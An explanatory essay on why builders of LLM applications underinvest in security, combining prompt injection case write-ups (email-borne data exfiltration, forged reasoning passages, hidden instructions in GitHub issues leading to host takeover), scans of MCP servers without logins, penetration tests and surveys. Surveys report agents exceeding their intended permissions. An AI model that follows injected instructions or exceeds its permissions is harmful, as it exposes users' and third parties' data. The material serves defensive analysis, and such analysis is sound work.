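# Why builders of LLM applications underinvest in security: an economic account

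## What does the builder of an LLM application have to protect?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on enormous amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An LLM application is a product that sends text to such a model and uses the output to answer people or take actions, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Its builder is the firm or person who designs and ships it, usually on a model that another company made. Many builders ship these products with weak protection against attack, even when they know the risks and could put partial defenses in place. The reason is partly technical, because nobody knows how to secure a language model completely, and may also be partly economic, because the builder pays for security while much of the benefit goes to other people. Security economics, which studies how incentives shape the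 protection of computer systems, helps to work out how much each reason explains.

### An email assistant and the people around it

A hypothetical firm of ten people sells an email assistant that connects to a mailbox, summarizes new messages, and drafts replies. On request, it also sends the replies or books meetings. It counts as an agent because it can use tools and take several steps on its own. Although the firm is hypothetical, the attacks described below hit real products.

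The firm is the builder. It buys access to its language model from a model provider, the company that trained the model. The assistant reaches mailboxes and calendars through connectors, small programs that often come from third parties. Connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data, are called MCP servers. The business customer, perhaps an accountancy practice with forty staff, signs the contract and pays the subscription, and its staff are the end users. The outsiders are the practice's clients, whose tax returns and bank details are in the mailbox, and anyone else who sends it email, which can include an attacker. They have no contract with the builder, and most don't know that the assistant exists.

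Most of what the builder has to protect belongs to somebody else. The messages concern the practice and its clients. An attacker who can send mail in an employee's name can hurt anyone who trusts that name. The builder also holds the credentials that give access to its customers' mailboxes, and a single leak could expose all of them. Its own direct stake is narrower, consisting of its reputation, its code, and its account with the model provider. Kim, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 128 papers, that an attacker can run up large bills on that account by triggering expensive calls.

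A builder who uses a connector has to trust its publisher, whom the builder may never have met. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes a copy of a legitimate email connector that was downloaded 1,500 times a week. Its publisher had added one line of code that sent him a blind copy of every message passing through. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the package became malicious only in version 1.0.16. A builder who had inspected an earlier version and then accepted updates automatically would have gained little from the inspection.

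### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that most clearly sets LLM applications apart from other software. An attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, so that the application serves the attacker. For example, a stranger might email the accountancy practice and hide in the message, perhaps in white letters on a white background, a request to gather other emails and forward them. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant gives the model the stranger's message along with the rest, and the model may follow the hidden request.

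Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of such attacks, records one on a commercial assistant, Superhuman AI, in January 2026. A user asked for a summary, and instructions injected into an email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages to a form the attacker controlled. Some of those messages were financial, legal or medical. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

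Prompt injection is older than most of the products it affects. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, quotes an account in The Economist that dates the term to the summer of 2022, when he and others coined it independently. The question is why four years of work have not removed the problem, when software engineers long ago dealt with one that looks very similar.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command for its database, so a visitor can get the database to run a command of his own. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap, so the database treats that text as data whatever it contains. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written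 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model offers no equivalent. The model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence, with no separate slot for data, and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from that sequence.

Model providers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the sequence in tags that show whether it came from the builder, the user or an outside tool, and by training the model to give some tags priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* whether models rely on these tags to identify where text came from. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognize, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage had carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn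 only the effect of the tag. The researchers then wrapped a whole conversation in the tag for user text. The classifiers still identified passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as its reasoning, with an average score of 85%, the same as when those passages carried the correct tag.

This matters for security because an attacker can choose the style of their text, even though the provider controls the tags. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues forged passages of reasoning to get the model to comply. When they reworded the passages to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

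Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Willison reports a public contest, written up in June 2026, in which some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The result is encouraging for anyone who sells an email assistant, but it is limited. Even if every attempt had been equally skilled, zero successes in 6,000 would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as one in 2,000, and sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

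The gap may be impossible to close entirely. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* says nobody knows whether a model can be immune while trusted commands and untrusted input share one channel. David C is more pessimistic. He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with real powers that someone without those powers can trick into using them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is confusable by nature. He therefore thinks builders should try to make attacks rarer and less harmful, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

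### Ordinary weaknesses and model-specific ones

The email assistant has ordinary software weaknesses as well as model-specific ones such as prompt injection, which gets more attention. The builder may forget to check logins on an administration page, leave a key in a public code repository, or give the assistant access to every mailbox in the practice when it needs only one. Engineers have known how to fix these ordinary weaknesses for decades. Model-specific weaknesses exist because the product includes a language model, and they have only partial remedies.

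*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for typically pooling faults in traditional program logic with faults that arise from the model's involvement. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes a classical weakness only if the model changes how an attack proceeds or what it achieves. For example, it includes SQL injection when a language model writes the database commands.

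Real incidents often combine model-specific weaknesses with ordinary ones. In the Superhuman case, the model treated an email as instructions, and the data left through a web-security setting that allowed the product to load images from a Google address. The builder could not make the model immune to such emails, but it could close that opening. A case from June 2026 was closer to an ordinary security failure. Attackers asked Meta's AI support bot to attach a new email address to Instagram accounts that were not theirs, and the bot complied. Willison remarks that this hardly qualifies as prompt injection. Meta had connected a chatbot to its account-recovery process without a reliable check that the person asking owned the account, and such a check requires no advance in AI.

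It is easier to blame a firm for leaving an ordinary weakness open than for leaving a model-specific one, because the ordinary weakness had a known fix at a roughly known price. With a model-specific weakness, the firm could have bought only a reduction in risk, often of uncertain size.

### What a builder can buy or build

| Defense | What it does in the email assistant | Weakness it addresses |
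| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | Makes users, programs and connectors prove their identity before they get access | Ordinary |
| Least privilege | Gives the assistant only the data and powers its task requires, such as one mailbox and no right to delete | Ordinary; also limits the damage from injection |
| Sandboxing | Runs the assistant in a closed environment that blocks unapproved files and internet addresses | Both, by limiting damage |
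| Human approval | Holds a risky action until the user confirms it | Both |
| Guardrails | Filter the model's inputs and outputs and block those they judge dangerous | Mainly model-specific |
| Separation by design | Keeps strangers' text away from the part that decides which tools to use | Model-specific |
| Logging | Records prompts, outputs and tool use, so that staff can spot and reconstruct an attack | Both, mostly after the fact |

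All of this is familiar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends some version of every item, as well as vetting third-party components. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which, taken literally, would rule out the email assistant for an accountancy practice.

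Least privilege is the easiest item to describe and one of the easiest to neglect. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of excessive privilege is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While a stranger's email is in the prompt, the assistant could do only what the builder would let that stranger do. This rule would have stopped the Superhuman attack, but it would also prevent some things customers want, such as asking the assistant to read a client's question and attach the right file from the archive.

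Separation by design is meant to keep more of the usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Kim and colleagues describe one way to do this, which divides the work between a planner and a processor. The planner receives the user's request ("summarize today's mail") and decides which tools to run. The processor reads the emails and returns a summary, but cannot call any tools. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, but it cannot make the assistant forward the mailbox, because the planner never receives it. This makes the agent less general, since it commits to a plan before reading the mail and cannot change that plan because of what the mail contains.

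Another approach leaves the model exposed to injected text but limits its ability to send data out. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant has all three almost by definition. Removing any one prevents data theft, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Injected text can still distort an answer, but attackers have more difficulty using it to extract data. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode sacrifices some functionality and is not meant for everyone.

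Human approval is a weaker safeguard for an assistant that sends mail than one might hope. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts wear users down until they approve without reading. When Anthropic, a model provider, slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for its own automated alternative. The testers were also using a coding tool, but an employee who confirms fifty routine emails a day is in much the same position.

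Guardrails are the easiest defense for a small builder to buy ready-made, but their reliability is disputed. Logging prevents little by itself, though David C notes that attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls can give early warning. The email assistant's logs may also contain clients' mail, in which case the builder has to protect them too.

### What it means to spend too little

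In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to missing technology. The paper is often taken as the start of security economics. Its leading example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint of fraud had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, so the banks grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) credits the economist Hal Varian with suggesting that the British banks were a case of moral hazard, meaning that they took less care because others bore the loss. Anderson and Varian organized the field's first workshop in June 2002.

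American banks spent less on security than European banks, but they spent it more effectively and suffered less fraud. The size of a security budget is therefore not evidence of how much care an organization takes.

Underinvestment means spending less on security than would minimize the total cost to everyone affected, counting both defenses and losses. In an invented example, the email assistant causes expected losses of $100,000 a year across all parties if the builder spends nothing on security. Spending $20,000 would cut the losses to $50,000, and spending $60,000 would cut them to $40,000. The total cost is then $100,000, $70,000 or $100,000, so $20,000 is the right amount. A builder that spends $60,000 is wasting money, and one that stops at $20,000 is not underinvesting, even though it accepts $50,000 of expected losses. But if only a quarter of any loss falls on the builder, its own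 cost is $25,000 if it spends nothing and $32,500 if it spends the right amount. It therefore spends nothing, which leaves everyone together $30,000 worse off than if it had spent $20,000.

No one in this example is foolish or ignorant. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* compares insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. It also repeats Varian's observation that a sensible person might pay $20 for antivirus software to protect his own hard disk, but nothing to stop his computer from attacking someone else's website.

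Applying the definition to real builders requires estimating how much each dollar of security spending reduces losses. This is often feasible for ordinary weaknesses, because it is easy to tell whether a login check exists, and its effect is well understood. The estimate is much less reliable for prompt injection, so the same modest budget could be a failure to protect the practice's clients or a reasonable refusal to pay for filters that a determined attacker would get around.

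## How much do builders defend their applications?

Researchers rarely see a builder's security budget, but they can check whether a particular defense exists. A login is the easiest to check, because anyone can send a request to a server on the public internet and see whether it requires credentials. Researchers did this on a large scale at least twice in 2026 for MCP servers, which connect an assistant to mailboxes, calendars and other tools.

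### Logins on connectors

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where strangers cannot reach them, and others run remotely, as services on the internet. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for remote servers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

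Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed key, which works much like a shared password. The other 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons, which lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

A missing login matters less if the server exposes nothing valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One let anyone query a company's customer database, which held more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from this case.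 The share of remote servers that expose real data must be lower than 40.55%, and it could be much lower. The builder of the email assistant could reasonably leave the login off a test connector that serves invented messages, but not off one that serves the accountancy practice's mail.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well OAuth protects the servers that use it. They confirmed 325 flaws across 119 servers, each of which had at least one. However, the 119 are far from a random sample of the 2,428. The tests worked only on servers that let new programs register themselves automatically, which reduced the number to 1,118. The researchers then dropped 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 7 that behaved abnormally, and 573 that they could not test. Of those 573, 316 were behind strict corporate access controls and are probably some of the best-protected servers in the set.

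The most common flaw affected 114 of the 119 servers. When a program registers with a server, it gives the address where the server should send proof that a user has approved access. The flawed servers accepted any address from anyone, so an attacker could register his own and trick a user into approving access. On 81 servers, the researchers could also skip or weaken a check that stops a thief from using a stolen approval code. Builders can fix both flaws with little effort by making the server refuse requests that leave out the check and accept only addresses that match an approved pattern. An attacker needs a user to click a link and approve the request, so even a flawed OAuth login usually protects a server better than no login.

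The figure in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) looks much worse, with an authentication weakness recorded on 380 of 414 audited servers, or 91.8%. Padilla, an independent security researcher, combined eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers, including the 414 audited. The weakness was a lack of OAuth, so a server that required a fixed key would also count among the 380, although the paper sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated.

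The results are easier to compare when both studies' figures use the same definitions:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers without OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |
| Servers that required no credentials at all | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 (23%) |

Padilla's figure is higher on the first measure and lower on the second. The first difference probably comes from the choice of servers. Padilla could audit only servers that accepted the tests, so servers that blocked strangers were less likely to be counted. The second difference is harder to explain. The 106 come from a single scan on July 21, and Padilla counted a server only if a stranger could run one of its tools. Some servers may show descriptions of their tools to anyone but require credentials to run them. Padilla also searched code repositories and MCP directories, which list servers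 that developers want other people to find.

Both studies suggest that many of these servers are experiments. Three days after the July 21 scan, 193 of its 464 servers (41.6%) had disappeared, as one would expect of previews, test runs and developers' laptops. But only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical had disappeared. Padilla infers that these critical servers probably support real work, although 41 is a small sample.

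An experiment can also be dangerous without holding any data. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested they could run commands on the host computer without a login. Anyone who found such a tool could take over the computer and might use it to attack someone else.

### Flaws in connector code

A login is only one of the defenses a connector needs. Padilla's audit also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including an SQL injection in a document-search server. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found similar ordinary weaknesses in public vulnerability records. The study started with 119 records that mentioned MCP and kept 24 after removing those that were incomplete or irrelevant (the abbreviation has other meanings). In 18 of the 24, the software passed input to the operating system, a file path or another sensitive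 component without checking it properly. Inadequate access control contributed to four.

Three of the 24 were critical flaws in a connector from Anthropic, which created the protocol. Anthropic has far more security expertise than a firm of ten people, so lack of knowledge or money can't fully explain ordinary weaknesses. Anthropic also fixed the two flaws that He and colleagues trace in detail, whereas a small builder might have no one assigned to read reports of flaws.

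Studies that scan source code find far fewer problems than studies that contact live servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites two of them. Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and Li and Gao identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 directory entries, or about 1.2%. These results are compatible with the higher ones, because source code doesn't show whether the operator of a live server turned on a login, and Li and Gao concentrated on misleading names and on directory descriptions. The reported share of MCP servers with a security problem can therefore range from about 1% to 100%, depending on the method. I would give little weight to any such percentage unless it is clear which servers the researchers tested and what they tested for.

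### Inspections of whole products

Connectors are only one part of an LLM application, and many belong to hobbyists. Commercial products might be better protected, since their makers have reputations and contracts to lose.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that a team at IBM Research ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The team found serious weaknesses in both products.

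One application was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and proposes repairs. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it, formatted to be invisible to human readers but not to the model. The developers had restricted the assistant to approved commands, chosen from those it used most in benchmark tests, but some of these had little-known features that could launch other commands. The testers used these features to take control of the machine that hosted the assistant, which let them reach stored copies of code from other repositories that used the service.

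The other product was a platform on which customers design their own agents. It let customers run their own code, as intended, but did little to contain that code. The code could connect to any outside address and find internal certificates and system details. Some data also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

The GitHub assistant's developers had a command filter and relied on the company's existing cloud monitoring, which failed to flag the attacks because the activity came from a trusted internal service. They also relied on user approval, since they considered a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But both products lacked effective isolation and least privilege, which would have limited the damage.

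Two products are too few to show how common such gaps are. I suspect the problem is worse than they suggest, because a builder that submits its product to a penetration test is probably more careful than average.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compared four open-source agents under identical conditions. The best known is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can work with files, email and calendars. The other three are similar but have different priorities. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, mostly with the default settings its makers recommend, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

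| Agent | Priority of the design | Successful attacks | Blocked | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | Broad functionality | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A small, readable code base | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | Running OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Each of the four agents had some standard protections and lacked others. IronClaw ran many tools in a sandbox and let them contact only approved web addresses. NemoClaw put the whole agent in a sandbox and filtered its network traffic. Nanobot's sandbox was off by default, but the researchers switched it on because the documentation recommends it. None of the four properly separated users' sessions, and an attacker could read other users' conversations on all of them. An attacker could also make all four send messages to outsiders.

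The totals are not a ranking, since overwriting an agent's program is much worse than listing its contacts. The tests also assumed that either the agent already accepted the attacker's messages or the user had installed his malicious add-on. But the results did not depend much on the language model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, most still worked, though some needed rewording and one failed.

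OpenClaw's result is surprising because its developers have built many defenses. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its code as of February 2026 and listed approval lists for contacts and tools, sandboxes, scans of add-ons, and an automatic check of the configuration. But the main session ran outside the sandbox by default, so an attacker wouldn't encounter the sandbox in a typical installation. The permission rules were also complicated enough that users could easily get them wrong. I think a typical installation is a better measure of protection than the code, since most users keep the defaults.

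*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found a similar pattern for testing and related checks. Across 157 open-source agent projects, such practices were common but did not cover the agents' whole workflow. The builders in these studies usually do something about quality and security, but their efforts leave parts of the product uncovered.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an early test in which 31 of 36 real applications were susceptible to prompt injection. This older result needs more caution because models have since become much more resistant, and because the test measured whether attacks worked, not whether builders had taken precautions. A new attack can get past every filter on the market, and an improved model may resist an old attack even if the builder added no filter.

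### What organizations report about themselves

Surveys can cover private systems that no outsider can scan, but they depend on what respondents know and are willing to say. In July, SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization, announced a survey by two security specialists, Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, that was meant to find out which AI systems organizations were protecting. It complained that existing surveys measured AI adoption, incidents and policies instead. Zeltser (2026) summarizes the results in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) and a survey described in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) both cover the access organizations give their agents. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI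 security breaches lacked basic*, reports on the AI section of IBM's annual study of data breaches.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Builders or users? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeltser | Over 300 security professionals | Zeltser and Yu ran it | Organizations securing their own AI, bought or built |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals | The alliance ran it; Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, distributes the report | Mainly organizations that run agents |
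| SecureWorld | 202 IT and security leaders at large companies | Cequence, a security vendor | Mainly companies that run agents |
| Joos | 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach | IBM, which sells security products | Organizations of any kind |

None of the figures below separates firms that build LLM applications for others from firms that only use them. The surveys also tend to miss small builders. The ten-person firm that makes the email assistant, for example, may not employ a security professional to answer them.

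Zeltser and Yu asked which kinds of tools organizations use to secure AI. Respondents relied most often on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, then on features built in by AI and cloud providers, then on controls their organizations had built, and least often on products made specifically for AI security. This order is reasonable if most of the danger comes from ordinary weaknesses, which existing tools were designed to catch.

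It looks less reasonable for agents. The assets least likely to have a dedicated control were the software that connects a model to its tools, the data that passes through an agent as it works, and the credentials the agent uses. Respondents also named the last two most often as worries. A dedicated control is one that an organization sets up for a particular asset, so an asset without one may still be protected. For example, a company's normal login system might cover its agents well. But Eykholt and colleagues found that existing monitoring can miss an agent that attacks from inside.

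About one in eight respondents said their organization had not yet decided who was accountable for AI security. These respondents were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose chief security officer was accountable. The group is small, and a company that has barely started using AI might have neither an accountable person nor a need for controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance found that 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, restates this as the much stronger claim that 74% of organizations give agents more privileges than they need. In the survey for Cequence, 94% of respondents were confident that their own agents did not have excess access, which seems to contradict the Alliance's finding, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Perhaps people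 notice the problem mainly in other companies' agents. The 74% and 94% figures both reflect respondents' opinions, so neither measures how many agents have too much access.

Answers about specific practices are more useful. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 22% said their organization applied its access rules to agents very consistently. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. According to the press release on Business Wire, 52% said agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for humans or other systems. Only 18% based an agent's access on permissions of its own, according to another Cloud Security Alliance article. An employee's account usually gives access to much more than any single task requires, so an agent that uses one is likely to violate the principle of least privilege even if nobody intended it to.

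A second survey by the alliance, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Vendors don't necessarily distort the answers, but they do choose the questions, and a vendor of agent security has little reason to ask which controls were unnecessary.

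In IBM's study, 92% of firms that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for AI. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* explains that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the fieldwork, and that all 602 organizations had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The study therefore cannot show how many firms without a breach lack the same controls. If that share is also 92%, the figure is no evidence of whether access controls prevent incidents. A firm that has just had an incident is also more likely to call its controls inadequate.

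Such a percentage can represent only a few firms. For the previous year's edition, ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reported that 13% of organizations had a breach related to their AI models, and that just 3% of those had proper access controls. If that sample was about as large as the latest one, 13% would be about 78 firms, and 3% of those would be two or three.

The same study has some evidence that spending will rise. In the main survey, 64% of organizations planned to spend more on security after their breach. When Ponemon surveyed 456 of them again in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the newest AI models could do in cyberattacks. The organizations may not follow through, and because their plans cover security in general, little of the money may go to their own LLM applications.

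### Comparisons with ordinary software

Missing defenses in LLM applications are easier to interpret when compared with how often other new software lacks them. New software of every kind ships with security flaws, and builders of LLM applications might be no worse than other developers.

The closest comparison is an earlier study, cited by Zhou and colleagues, that tested 100 ordinary OAuth providers, the services that handle logins for websites and apps. It found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed, so it is hardly surprising that all 119 MCP servers had a flaw. The two groups differed more on the check against stolen approval codes, which researchers could get around at 43% of the ordinary providers that supported it and at 68% of the MCP servers. This suggests that MCP servers are worse, though the studies chose their samples differently. OAuth was also about ten years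 old when the ordinary providers were tested, whereas the MCP specification had included it for only about a year.

He et al. found that 87.5% of their 24 MCP vulnerabilities were rated high or critical, a large share compared with software in general. They urge caution because the sample is small and consists only of flaws that someone chose to report. Connectors also tend to have access to files and databases, which would make the same programming mistake more serious than elsewhere.

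Padilla compares MCP with Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data systems that originally accepted network connections without a login and later needed a large clean-up. If the comparison is right, builders of LLM applications are repeating a mistake common in young infrastructure, and the explanation need not be specific to AI. But Padilla doesn't report what share of Elasticsearch and Redis servers lacked a login when those systems were as new as MCP. A fair test would count how many other internet services launched by similar developers in the same months lacked a login, but none of these studies did this.

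### What a cost benchmark would require

Makers of ordinary software may spend too little on security, so even a reliable comparison with them would not show that builders of LLM applications underinvest. The test for underinvestment is the total cost to everyone affected, which none of the scans or surveys measures.

Choi's paper is the nearest thing to a benchmark, but it is theoretical. It models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Write *a* for the scale of deployment and *d* for security spending. The probability of a breach is *a*/(*a* + *d*), so a breach is certain if the firm spends nothing and becomes less likely as it spends more. A breach costs *L* × *a*, where *L* is larger when losses are more severe and when the AI has more access. The expected loss and the security spending together come to

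*L* × *a*²/(*a* + *d*) + *d*.

For a fixed scale of deployment, this total is lowest when *d* = *a*(√*L* − 1). The firm should spend 2*a* if *L* is 9 and *a* if *L* is 4. If *L* is 1 or less, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar of security would save less than a dollar of losses. Choi aims to show that better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it when losses are large, and does not estimate *L* for any real firm.

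The formula is a simplification, but it shows why a count of missing defenses can't establish whether builders invest too little. A scan records the same result for any two builders with no login on a connector. One may be running a demonstration with a low *L* and be right to save the effort, while the other exposes a customer database and is making an expensive mistake. *L* would also have to include the losses of people outside the firm, such as the accountancy practice's clients, to show whether society as a whole would gain from more protection.

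For some defenses, a rough estimate of *L* is enough. A login costs little, and the company that exposed 5,000 customer records had intended to restrict access anyway, so it is hard to imagine a value of *L* that would justify leaving the database open. Even for logins, though, somebody has to find out what each server exposes, and Zhou and colleagues have left the rest of that work on the open servers for later.

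## Who bears the losses that builders do not?

If a criminal had copied the unprotected customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, the company would have paid for an investigation and perhaps lost some business, while the people listed in it would have received the fraudulent calls and emails. A builder that bears only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. A standard model in security economics shows how large this effect can be.

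### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Write *z* for the amount the firm spends, *S*(*z*) for the probability of a breach after that spending, and *L* for the loss if a breach happens. The firm chooses *z* to make

*z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*

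as small as possible. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always makes a breach less likely, but that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop when another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose the probability of a breach of the email assistant is *S*(*z*) = 0.5/(1 + *z*/100,000), where *z* is the builder's spending on security in dollars, and a breach costs everyone affected a total of $1 million. If the builder spends nothing, the probability of a breach is 50%. The first $100,000 lowers it to 25%, and the next $100,000 lowers it only to about 17%. The numbers are invented, but the formula belongs to one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb analyze.

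A builder that bears the whole loss chooses its security spending *z* to minimize *z* + 500,000/(1 + *z*/100,000). The minimum is where (1 + *z*/100,000)² = 5, so the builder spends about $123,600. If it bears only a share *s* of the loss, the 5 becomes 5*s*, and its spending falls quickly as *s* shrinks.

| Builder's share of the loss | Security spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss to everyone | Total expected cost |
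| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $123,600 | 22% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| 30% | $22,500 | 41% | $408,200 | $430,700 |
| 20% or less | $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The builder that bears 30% of the loss spends 82% less on security than the one that bears all of it. A builder that bears 20% or less spends nothing, because the first dollar of security reduces everyone's combined losses by $5, and the builder's share of that saving is at most $1.

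At a 30% share, the low budget costs everyone together about $83,500 more than the right one, but it saves the builder money. The builder's own expected cost is about $144,900, compared with about $190,700 if it spent the right amount. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, calls this kind of behavior "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) and attributes it to externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it.

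Gordon and Loeb also prove that, for both of their families of functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. For the formula used here the limit is 25%, and the builder that bears the whole loss comes close to it, at 24.7%. The rule counts only the firm's own loss, so a builder with a 30% share would take 37% of $150,000 rather than of the full $500,000. That builder could follow the rule and still spend far too little to protect everyone else.

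The model has several other assumptions that matter for LLM applications:

- There are no fixed costs. In practice a penetration test or a sandbox has a minimum price, which makes the effect of a small share worse. The builder with a 30% share gains only about $5,100 from spending its $22,500 instead of nothing. If it also had to pay $10,000 to get started, it would give up, although the full program would still be worth about $143,000 to everyone together.
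- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, and no loss is catastrophic. A ten-person firm that one breach could ruin might spend more out of caution. But it also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care how far a loss exceeds that amount.
- The threat stays the same whatever the firm does, and there is only one period. Real attackers choose their targets, and a builder that holds the credentials for 10,000 mailboxes is a better target than one that holds ten.

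Low spending on security doesn't always result from bearing a small share of the losses. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, protecting information that is already very vulnerable is extremely expensive. In one example with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the initial probability of a breach is below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. For the same reason, if determined attackers nearly always get past a filter against prompt injection, the filter may not be worth buying even for a builder that pays for every loss.

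### Who pays when attackers break into the email assistant

The 30% share is invented, like the rest of the example, but it is easy to see how a builder's share could be small. Suppose an attacker steals the builder's credentials for the accountancy practice's mailbox. He downloads several years of tax returns, then writes to the practice's clients, posing as an employee, and asks them to pay their next bill into a different bank account.

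| Who | What they may lose | What they could have done beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder | The cost of investigation and repair, refunds, canceled subscriptions | Chosen better defenses |
| The accountancy practice | Staff time, clients who leave, the cost of notifying the others | Chosen another product, or given this one less access |
| The practice's clients | Money sent to the wrong account, private tax and bank details | Almost nothing |
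| Connected services, such as the email host | The cost of investigating, answering customers, and cutting off the assistant | Set stricter conditions for access |

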